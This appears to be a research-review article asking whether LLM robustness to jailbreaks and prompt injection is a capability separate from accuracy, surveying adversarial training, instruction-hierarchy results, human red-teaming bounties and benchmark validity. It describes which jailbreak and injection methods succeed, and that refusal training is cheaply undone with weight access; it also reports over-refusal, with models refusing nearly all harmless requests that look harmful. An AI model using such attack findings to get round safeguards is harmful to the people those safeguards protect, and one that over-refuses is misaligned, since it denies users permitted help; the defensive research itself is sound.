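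The classifier can't distinguish these 950 examples from the original 50, where following the reliable feature gave the wrong label. It followed that feature in at most 10 of the 50, or 20%, so it will follow it in at most 20% of the 950 and get at most 190 right. In the remaining 50 examples, all the evidence points to the wrong label, and a classifier that made all 10 of its mistakes on the original 50 gets every one wrong. That classifier gets 190 out of 1,000 right, or 19%.

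A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Raising accuracy without an attack from 95% to 99% lowers accuracy under attack by at least 76 points. Robustness can therefore change far more than accuracy even where a trade-off between them is unavoidable.

### Why the theorem may not apply to language models

The proof assumes that every feature the attacker can't change is an imperfect guide to the label, and that the attacker can make an example look exactly like one with the opposite label without changing its true label. Under these assumptions, no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because the conflict comes from the task.

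Typos in a maths problem don't usually meet these conditions. The garden problem still contains everything a careful reader needs, so a solver that is both accurate and robust is possible. Tsipras and colleagues point out that a model might still rely on brittle clues even when better ones exist, and training it to ignore the brittle ones could then lower its accuracy. But this is a practical obstacle that better training might overcome.

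With jailbreaks, accuracy and robustness concern different requests, so the theorem doesn't prevent a model from solving every maths problem and refusing every request for a weapon. The closest parallel to the theorem is a student and a poisoner asking an identical chemistry question, because the model can't help one and refuse the other without knowing more about them. Refusing both would wrongly turn away the student, but that is over-refusal rather than lower accuracy on exams.

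For prompt injection, a label showing where text came from may be a nearly perfectly reliable feature. The software around a model can usually track which text came from a web page or file and label it as outside material. If an attacker can't forge the label, it is in principle always enough to determine whose instructions the model should follow, but getting the model to use it that way is difficult.

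### Why images and text differ

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a model more robust. The developer repeatedly searches for changes that make the model fail and trains it to behave correctly despite them. For language models, He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, describe a version that minimises:

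loss on normal input + λ × loss under the worst change found

"Loss" measures error, and λ sets how much weight the developer gives to robustness. Searching through possible wordings is slow, so many researchers use latent adversarial training, which changes the numbers inside the model instead of the words. This still requires a lot of computation, and He et al. estimate that an eight-step search for the worst change takes about two-thirds of it.

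Adversarial training often lowers accuracy in image models. *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) cites an 8% drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For language models such as BERT, which mainly classify text, it cites a 1% gain on a set of news articles. But robustness improved much less in the language models, by about 10% compared with 40% in the image models.

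Their explanation is that real inputs occupy only a small part of the space of numbers a model can represent. Some adversarial changes produce points inside that region, which resemble new examples, so training on them can improve accuracy. Training on points outside the region does more to help the model resist attacks but less to help it with ordinary inputs. Altinisik and colleagues found that changes to the early layers of BERT-like models tended to stay inside the region, while changes to the early layers of image models tended to leave it.

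Models that generate text, including Llama 2, resembled the image models. If the explanation is right, adversarial training should tend to reduce chatbots' accuracy. But the comparison covers only a few models of each kind, and a better method could overcome this tendency.

### Jailbreak training and maths scores

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King et al., 2026) compared several forms of adversarial training on two small Llama models. Ordinary latent training taught the models to refuse harmful requests. Continuous training did the same but changed the numbers that represent the input words. The new method, trait training, used 66 statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care", and taught the models to agree with the good ones and disagree with the bad ones. It did not include any harmful requests.

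The second column of the table is the average success rate of five jailbreak methods. The multiple-choice exam MMLU and the school maths problems in GSM8K measure accuracy.

| Model and training | Jailbreak success | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 21.6% | 63.0% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent | 1.6% | 61.3% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, continuous | 9.8% | 60.5% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, trait | 1.8% | 61.4% | 73.7% |
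| Llama 2 7B, original | 20.0% | 46.4% | 24.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, latent | 0.2% | 43.8% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, continuous | 21.2% | 45.4% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, trait | 16.6% | 46.4% | 24.3% |

On Llama 3, latent and trait training gave almost the same protection, but latent training lowered scores on the maths problems by 30 points and trait training by less than two. Most of the 30-point loss therefore came from the method, not from robustness itself. On Llama 2, trait training preserved accuracy but added little robustness, so the result doesn't hold for every model.

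How much accuracy a model loses also depends on how we measure it. Latent training barely changed Llama 3's MMLU score, so someone who checked only that exam would have missed the loss. Choosing one of four options may be less easily disrupted than writing out several steps of working.

Trait training has another drawback that neither exam measures. The trained Llama 3 refused 97.3% of harmless requests written to look harmful, compared with 99.6% after latent training. Le and colleagues describe the lower rate as better calibration, but both models refused nearly all of these requests. Some of the extra robustness may therefore come from refusing anything that looks harmful.

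Continuous training made Llama 2 more robust to one kind of jailbreak but less robust to another. It cut the success rate of GCG, which adds strings of odd characters to the request, from 40% to 16%. But it raised the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites the request in ordinary language, from 15% to 37%.

### A costly shortcut in prompt-injection training

Training against prompt injection shows even more clearly how a poor method can create a false trade-off. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) studied a defence that plants an extra instruction in outside text and trains the model to prefer answering the user's request over following the planted instruction.

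An earlier version of the defence always put the planted instruction at the end, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's. In one test, a user asked a model to read a letter from the landlord and adjust a rent payment, and the model returned nothing. Chen and colleagues fixed this by putting about half of the planted instructions at the start.

The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. Both defended versions were trained on the model's own answers. AgentDojo and InjecAgent are prompt injection tests, and AgentDojo also measures how many ordinary tasks a model completes.

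| Measure | Original | Planted last | Planted first or last |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro score | 67.7% | 59.9% | 67.6% |
| GPQA Diamond score | 50.0% | 38.9% | 48.0% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent attack success | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |

The two defended models were about equally secure, but the first lost 11 points on GPQA Diamond while the second lost two. Since GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, a two-point loss could easily be chance. The second model also completed far more ordinary AgentDojo tasks than the original.

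The first model's perfect record on AgentDojo is weak evidence of robustness, because an assistant that does almost nothing is hard to hijack. *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an undefended Llama 3.1 8B completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks on the paper's version of AgentDojo. That is usually too few for an attack to have any effect, and the model's attack success rate was also zero, so no defence could have lowered it.

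Independent tests confirm that the defence helps, but not that it is nearly perfect. On the INFUSE prompt-injection benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues found that it cut the attack success rate from 29.6% to 7.8% on the 70B model and from 25.8% to 11.5% on an 8B model.

### Testing the result on human attackers

The clearest evidence that robustness can change while accuracy stays the same comes from OpenAI. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the most trusted instruction when instructions conflict. Another model wrote attacks, tested them on GPT-5-Mini and revised them as GPT-5-Mini improved.

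The researchers used easy tasks, such as never revealing a PIN or always including the word "kiwi", so a failure would usually mean that the model had obeyed the wrong person, not that it couldn't do the task. A small program checked each answer, which avoided the errors of a language-model judge. They also mixed in harmless requests that looked forbidden, and some ordinary tasks to preserve the model's other abilities.

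The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success. The attackers could keep refining their attempts. They made about 33 attempts per assignment against the original model and 52 against the trained one.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments in which the attacker succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| GPQA Diamond score | 83% | 83% |
| AIME 2024 maths score | 93% | 94% |
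| Chats preferred to those of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |
| Score for matching users' preferred style | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Robustness improved greatly with no measurable loss of accuracy, though the model became slightly less pleasant to talk to. The human attackers worked on the same types of task the model had trained on, so the result may overstate the method's benefit. Gains varied on other tests, with resistance to OpenAI's own set of prompt injections rising from 44% to 100%, but resistance to a public set rising only from 88% to 91%.

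Guo and colleagues also tried leaving out the harmless requests that looked forbidden. Average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on sensitive requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. In this experiment, the trade-off was mainly between robustness and helpfulness.

### How far the gains carry

Developers can easily overestimate how much robustness they have added if they test only with old attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes adding adversarial training to Gemini 2.5. Attacks that had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 worked 18% of the time on the new model. When the testers designed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, one method still succeeded 94.6% of the time in a test with calendar events, while another method's success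 rate fell from 98.6% to zero in the same test.

Across three methods and two scenarios, the average drop was about 47 points. Gemini 2.5 also did well in public chatbot rankings, so the training clearly didn't ruin the model. But it differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways, which makes this weaker evidence than a comparison of one model before and after training. DeepMind suspects that greater capability made some attacks written in natural language more effective, partly offsetting the effect of the training.

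A defence may leave accuracy unchanged because it does little. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) independently tested GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to prioritise trusted instructions. The model remained useful on ordinary tasks, but an existing attack succeeded 68% of the time on one benchmark and 75% on another.

Training a model to do better at particular tasks can make it less robust. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that this often made Llama 2 models more sensitive to altered inputs and substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Vulnerability to jailbreaks increased more in the chat versions, perhaps because they had more safety training that could be undone.

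### Adding instructions without retraining

Robustness can change without any change to the model itself. Nguyen and colleagues tested five defences in INFUSE on five models, using 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks on which the models were especially vulnerable. Because of this choice of tasks, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence, far above the full benchmark's average.

| Defence | Average attack success |
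|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Repeated safety instructions | 14.3% |
| Labels around outside text | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing outside text | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a separate filter | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a separate filter | 44.0% |

The most effective defence put the user's task in brackets and told the model to follow only that task. It added a reminder each time the model read something new. These few extra sentences changed the model's robustness greatly, even though its weights (the numbers set during training) stayed the same.

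The safety instructions raised task success by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Labelling outside text lowered Gemma's task success by 18.3 points.

These figures don't measure how the instructions affect ordinary accuracy, because the runs with defences all appear to have included attacks. Gemini's large gain may mean only that the attacks no longer diverted it from the user's task. Some models also faced slightly different tasks with and without the defence, so part of each change could come from that difference.

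### More time to reason

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. Longer reasoning usually improves accuracy on hard problems. If it also improves robustness, accuracy and robustness share at least one cause.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether more reasoning made o1-preview and o1-mini more robust. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text, in which an attacker tried to make it answer 42. With more reasoning, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, even though the researchers hadn't trained the models against them.

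The exception was requests for harmful information, where attackers often still found a wording that worked. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. It is clear whether 42 answers the problem, but the rules are too vague to settle whether general information about plagiarism breaks them, so more time to think doesn't help much.

Reasoning helped much less in the 2025 agent competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and that longer reasoning made a negligible difference for o3-mini. The difference from the earlier results may be because the competition's attacks came from skilled people and targeted messier rules.

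A newer paper, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), found that longer reasoning helped against some attacks but not others. The researchers gave 12 open models between 100 and 16,000 tokens (pieces of words) for reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at the limit and added "Wait" if a model tried to stop early.

- **Injected instructions:** QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of them with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest.
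- **Attempts to extract a secret:** the same model resisted about 60% with the shortest reasoning and 80% with the longest.
- **Plain harmful requests:** Qwen3-8B refused about 70% however long it reasoned.

The prompts told the models to ignore instructions in the outside text, so longer reasoning may have helped mainly by giving them time to apply that rule. Cutting a model off after 100 tokens probably lowers its accuracy too, so accuracy and robustness probably rose together in the first two results.

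Conversely, the third result suggests that accuracy can change without robustness changing. Longer reasoning didn't affect Qwen3-8B's refusal of harmful requests, but it may have made the model better at maths, as it does for most such models. This is an inference, because Wu and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy in these tests.

They also found that longer reasoning can make a model less secure if attackers can read it. One model's reasoning stayed free of the injected task about 90% of the time with the shortest reasoning limit but less than 20% with the longest. More text gives more chances for something unwanted to appear. How much this matters depends on the attack. A secret that appears in the reasoning has already leaked, but an injected instruction does little harm there if the model never acts on it.

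*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. In its experiments, extra reasoning helped most when a model was already fairly robust, for example because of adversarial training. Model size didn't explain the pattern. If this is right, reasoning strengthens what a model has already learned about resisting attacks but does little to make up for its absence.

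### Investment in safeguards

Results from deployed systems also suggest that developers can improve robustness by working on it directly. AISI tested two systems, released six months apart, with requests related to biological misuse. The time its experts needed for a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes for the first system to more than seven hours for the second. An already public method broke the first system, but the experts had to invent a new one for the second.

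AISI credits the added training and monitoring, as well as faster work to find and fix jailbreaks, and Davies contrasts this investment with "just models getting smarter". This fits the training experiments, but it is weaker evidence on its own because the two systems may also have differed in capability, and the result of a single search for a jailbreak can depend on luck.

Robustness is also easy to remove. AISI notes that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo its refusal training. AISI's own jailbreaks, which don't change the weights, produced harmful answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Refusal training seems to affect whether a model answers much more than its ability to answer.

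### The model and the system around it

A developer can also block attacks without making the model more robust. Suppose a separate program reads every answer and deletes the harmful ones. Attackers will succeed less often, but the model is as easy to trick as before. Its exam scores won't change either, unless the program deletes some correct answers. This result can't show whether robustness and accuracy are separate traits of the model.

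The useful comparison for this question is between versions of the model with all outside filters switched off. Guo and colleagues tested their trained model both alone and with a monitor. Training reduced the attackers' success rate from 36.2% to 11.7%, and adding the monitor reduced it to 7.1%. Only the first drop reflects a change in the model, and the second is small enough to be chance. The safeguards AISI credits for its seven hours include both training and monitoring, so their effects can't be separated.

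Defences outside the model don't always work, and they can reduce performance more than robustness training does. Nguyen and colleagues tested one that blocks any command not on a list of permitted actions. It gave GPT-4o-mini no clear protection and cut its task success from 54% to 17%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, attack success rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. They had adapted the defence to software it wasn't designed for, so the original might do better. Neither model had changed, but someone who saw only the final scores might have concluded that GPT-4o-mini had become less capable and Claude less robust.

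## Would a low correlation make robustness a separate capability?

A low correlation wouldn't by itself make robustness a separate capability. It would mean that accuracy is a poor predictor of robustness in the models tested, but the robustness tests might still not measure anything coherent, or might measure something other than a capability.

### Two checks on what a test measures

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out two checks for a test. A test has discriminant validity if it doesn't merely repeat a test of something else, and convergent validity if its results agree with those of different tests of the same trait.

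*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of poor discriminant validity. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Across 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias.

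A random number generator would pass the discriminant check. If each of 26 models got a random "robustness score", the correlation between those scores and capability would fall between −0.4 and 0.4 about 96% of the time, so it would nearly always count as low by Ren and colleagues' standard. But a second set of random scores wouldn't agree with the first, so the generator would fail the convergent check.

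Repeatable scores aren't enough to show a separate capability either. The number of letters in a model's name is the same every time you count it and probably has little to do with accuracy, but it doesn't measure robustness. Different robustness tests have to agree with each other, preferably when they use different scoring methods. Desai and colleagues found that sharing a scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Two jailbreak tests might therefore agree partly because both use a language model as the judge.

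### How robustness tests do on both checks

Perturbation tests do poorly at separating robustness from accuracy and at giving consistent results across benchmarks. Raw scores on altered questions partly reflect accuracy. In the agent tests by Xu and colleagues, the share of its score that a model kept under perturbation on one benchmark barely predicted the share it kept on the other.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested 41 models on 50 forbidden requests put into three published jailbreak templates. They measured capability by averaging standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA. The correlation between capability and jailbreak robustness was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60. Unlike the results from the competitions and INFUSE, this excludes both zero and 0.675, the typical correlation between two capability benchmarks. The interval would be wider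 if it allowed for similarities between models from the same developer.

Wang and colleagues also tested some of these models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and InjecAgent, a prompt-injection test. Comparing the results can show whether the same models resist different kinds of attack.

| Safety scores compared | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and harmful agent tasks | 19 | 0.72 |
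| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | 21 | 0.21 |
| Prompt injection and harmful agent tasks | 18 | −0.24 |

The top two correlations adjust for capability, but the last one, which comes from the individual models' published scores, does not. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score on the harmful tasks (0.89) but resisted only 32% of injected commands. GPT-4.1 nano resisted 94% of injected commands but had a safety score of only 0.42. Llama's score may overstate its safety, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

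The correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the two tests converge, though both measure compliance with harmful requests and both use OpenAI models as graders. Resistance to prompt injection doesn't clearly converge with either, but with 21 models the interval around the correlation of 0.21 runs from roughly −0.26 to 0.60, so a moderate relationship is possible.

Agreement between safety benchmarks also depends on the subject of the requests. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared how five sets of harmful requests ranked 13 open models. The rankings correlated at 0.84 on average for requests about fraud, but at only 0.29 for requests about privacy. Three of the models had been modified to remove their refusals. Such extreme models tend to raise correlations, so agreement among ordinary models may be lower.

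Weak convergence doesn't always mean the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that needn't correlate. Robustness might be a useful checklist in the same way, but then it wouldn't be a single dimension.

### Four explanations for a low correlation

Even if scores on several robustness tests correlate with one another but not with accuracy, a separate capability may not be the cause. The explanations below lead to different predictions.

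| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| An ability to recognise manipulation | Robust models resist several kinds of attack without refusing more harmless requests |
| Readiness to refuse | Models that resist jailbreaks also refuse more plain harmful requests and more harmless ones, but are no better at ignoring injected commands |
| Developer spending | Models from one developer are similarly robust even if their capabilities differ, and are most robust where the developer has worked hardest |
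| Several unrelated traits | Resistance to one kind of attack doesn't predict resistance to another |

Models' readiness to refuse could explain much of the jailbreak evidence. In tests by Wang and colleagues, jailbreak robustness correlated with safety on harmful agent tasks but only weakly with resistance to injected commands. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, and later Desai and colleagues, found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

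But readiness to refuse can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI made GPT-5-Mini much more robust while keeping over-refusal low, which suggests that the model also got better at telling which instructions to follow. Readiness to refuse explains robustness to prompt injection even less well, because the right response there is usually to ignore the planted command and finish the user's task.

There is also some evidence that developer spending affects robustness. Wang and colleagues compared seven developers with at least three models each. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for about 57% of the remaining variation in how models ranked on jailbreaks. Some of that would arise by chance with so few models per developer, and developers differ in more than spending. Still, the result fits Davies's view that investment, not capability, has driven the improvement in safeguards.

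Developer spending is compatible with the other explanations, because it might make models differ by changing their ability to recognise manipulation or their readiness to refuse. One developer could pay for better recognition while another simply trained its model to refuse more.

Robustness to jailbreaks correlates weakly with robustness to prompt injection, which supports the idea that they are separate traits. Within prompt injection, though, models rank in a fairly consistent order, so there may be one trait for each kind of attack rather than one for each individual attack.

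### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). It provides tests for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, agreeableness and conformity. Readiness to refuse isn't one of the 28, but it fits the paper's description of a propensity.

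Too much of a propensity can make a model worse at a task, whereas more of a capability shouldn't. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average, at $15. Someone too cautious would take the $10, and someone too reckless would try for the $500.

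They model this by multiplying two logistic curves:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that works well, a sets how sharply performance changes near those limits, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. Without an upper limit, the formula reduces to the two-parameter logistic model used for ordinary abilities.

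Suppose θ is a model's readiness to refuse. A request for a weapon has only a lower limit, say 0, because no amount of readiness to refuse is too much for it. A harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program has only an upper limit, say 1. With a set to 2, the chances of handling each correctly are:

| Model | Refuses the weapon request | Answers the harmless question |
|---|---|---|
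| Moderate readiness to refuse (θ = 0.5) | 73% | 73% |
| High readiness to refuse (θ = 3) | Nearly 100% | 2% |

A test with only weapon requests would make the second model look far more robust. If the first model instead got better at distinguishing the two requests, its curves would become steeper. With a = 6, it would handle each request correctly 95% of the time. To tell whether a gain in jailbreak robustness reflects an ability or just a propensity, researchers need to check whether over-refusal also rose.

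A single propensity can also look like two abilities. Desai and colleagues found that two traits predicted answers to refusal and over-refusal tests better than one did. But in their one-trait model, more of the trait improves every score, so the model can't represent a readiness to refuse that raises refusal scores and lowers over-refusal scores.

The size of a correlation doesn't show whether a test measures a capability or a propensity. Ren and colleagues found that knowledge of ethics correlated with capability at 0.82, as one would expect of a capability. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, is a propensity, but capability also predicted it quite well, with resistance to sycophancy correlating at −0.67.

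Accuracy also reflects more than capability. A model that tends to answer when it doesn't know will do badly on questions whose right answer is "I can't tell". Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried to predict which questions 12 models would get right. Adding propensities to their capability measures raised AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) by 0.019 on benchmarks not used in fitting, but made no detectable difference on new questions from benchmarks that were. The effect is small, but it means that accuracy and robustness can each depend on both capabilities and propensities.

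### A correlation describes a panel

The correlation between accuracy and robustness depends on which models are measured, so it can change even if the causes of robustness stay the same.

The five models in the invented table at the start were 50% to 90% accurate and resisted 40% to 80% of attacks, with zero correlation between accuracy and robustness. Suppose the developers had instead trained the more accurate models to be more robust, so that the least accurate model resisted 40% of attacks, the next 50%, and so on up to 80%. The correlation would then be 1, but the set of robustness scores and the training needed to resist an attack would be the same.

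Real correlations also depend on which models are tested. Wang and colleagues first compared AgentHarm scores with how often models recognise harmless records of an agent's behaviour as harmless. Across seven models, the correlation was −0.64. Models that were safer on harmful tasks tended to misjudge more harmless records as harmful, which seemed to be a trade-off caused by general suspicion. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

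The correlation between capability and jailbreak robustness rose from 0.08 with 21 models to 0.34 with 41. The difference could be due to chance or to a change in which developers and models the panel included.

Failing to find a correlation across a small set of models is weak evidence that two things are separate. Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship between safety scores and success on ordinary agent tasks after adjusting for capability. But with about 20 models, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or higher, so they say the result doesn't establish discriminant validity.

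Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use written guidelines to rate what each question demands, instead of estimating this from other models' answers. A model's score therefore stays the same when new models join the panel. The correlation between two such scores would still depend on which models the panel included.

### How to report accuracy and robustness

If accuracy doesn't predict robustness well among the models a buyer is considering, the buyer needs a robustness test. This is true whether the models differ in robustness because of an ability, a propensity or a security budget.

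Developers and testers should report robustness separately for each kind of attack. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, no one could have used high scores against jailbreaks to identify which models ignored injected commands. Developers and testers should also report jailbreak results next to over-refusal rates.

A report that averages accuracy and robustness needs to state the weights, because they can decide which model scores higher. GPT-4.1's published scores are 66% on GPQA and 60% for safety on AgentHarm, while Claude 3 Haiku's are 33% and 81%. With equal weights, GPT-4.1 leads by 63 to 57. If safety counts twice as much, Claude 3 Haiku leads by 65 to 62. Neither set of weights is correct for everyone, since a company that lets strangers use its agent may care more about safety than a mathematician working alone.

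Averaging several safety tests is also risky. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimates how well models' relative positions on such an average would hold if the benchmarks and surrounding software changed. The estimate was 0.25, where 1 is perfect reliability, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. Because it came from only a few models, this result doesn't prove that the average is useless, but it gives no good reason to base a decision on that average.

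Reports should also describe the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends that benchmarks for buyers or regulators come with an explanation of why each attack and hazard is included or left out, and of what isn't covered. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend publishing the judge, its instructions and the threshold for counting an answer as unsafe. In their tests, one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places in a ranking of 13 when they changed the benchmark components.

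Separate reporting has limits too. It costs more, and even a detailed report covers only the attacks tried.

### Should researchers prefer tests that capability doesn't predict?

Ren and colleagues think researchers should design safety tests whose scores capability doesn't predict. If a score rises whenever a developer trains a larger model, the developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. They call this "safetywashing". They also argue that scores that rise with capability will probably improve anyway as models get larger, so safety researchers could do more good by working on problems that would otherwise persist.

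Better scoring can sometimes remove the effect of capability from a measure. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy because it also depends on how often the model is right. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. Robustness scoring can be improved in a similar way by reporting the share of correct answers that stay correct after typos are added, instead of accuracy after the typos.

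A low correlation doesn't necessarily make a benchmark good. In the test with harmless records of agent behaviour, the share that a model correctly called harmless correlated with MMLU at only 0.16, but a model could get a perfect score by calling every record harmless. Averaging performance on harmless and unsafe records removes that loophole, but the resulting score correlated with MMLU at 0.71, so choosing the measure with the lower correlation would mean choosing the one that is easier to game.

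A property can also matter for safety even if capability improves it. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable models can become more truthful, but stress that these models may also be more dangerous if misused. A hospital should care whether typos make a model recommend the wrong dose, even if next year's larger model will make fewer such mistakes. The correlation helps determine how much special research the problem needs, but the hospital still has to know its current model's error rate.

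A strong correlation doesn't show that capability gains will make models robust soon. If each more capable model resists just one more attack in a thousand, the rank correlation is perfect but progress is very slow. One of the paper's authors wrote in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* that where scores differ little between weak and strong models, targeted safety work might produce much larger gains than capability does, even if the correlation is high.

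Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking correlations as training methods change. They suggest that if a widely adopted technique made robustness rise with capability, researchers could move on to other problems. That makes sense if the technique keeps working without much further effort. But if the two rose together only because developers kept spending more on security for their best models, the correlation would be a poor reason to stop that security work.
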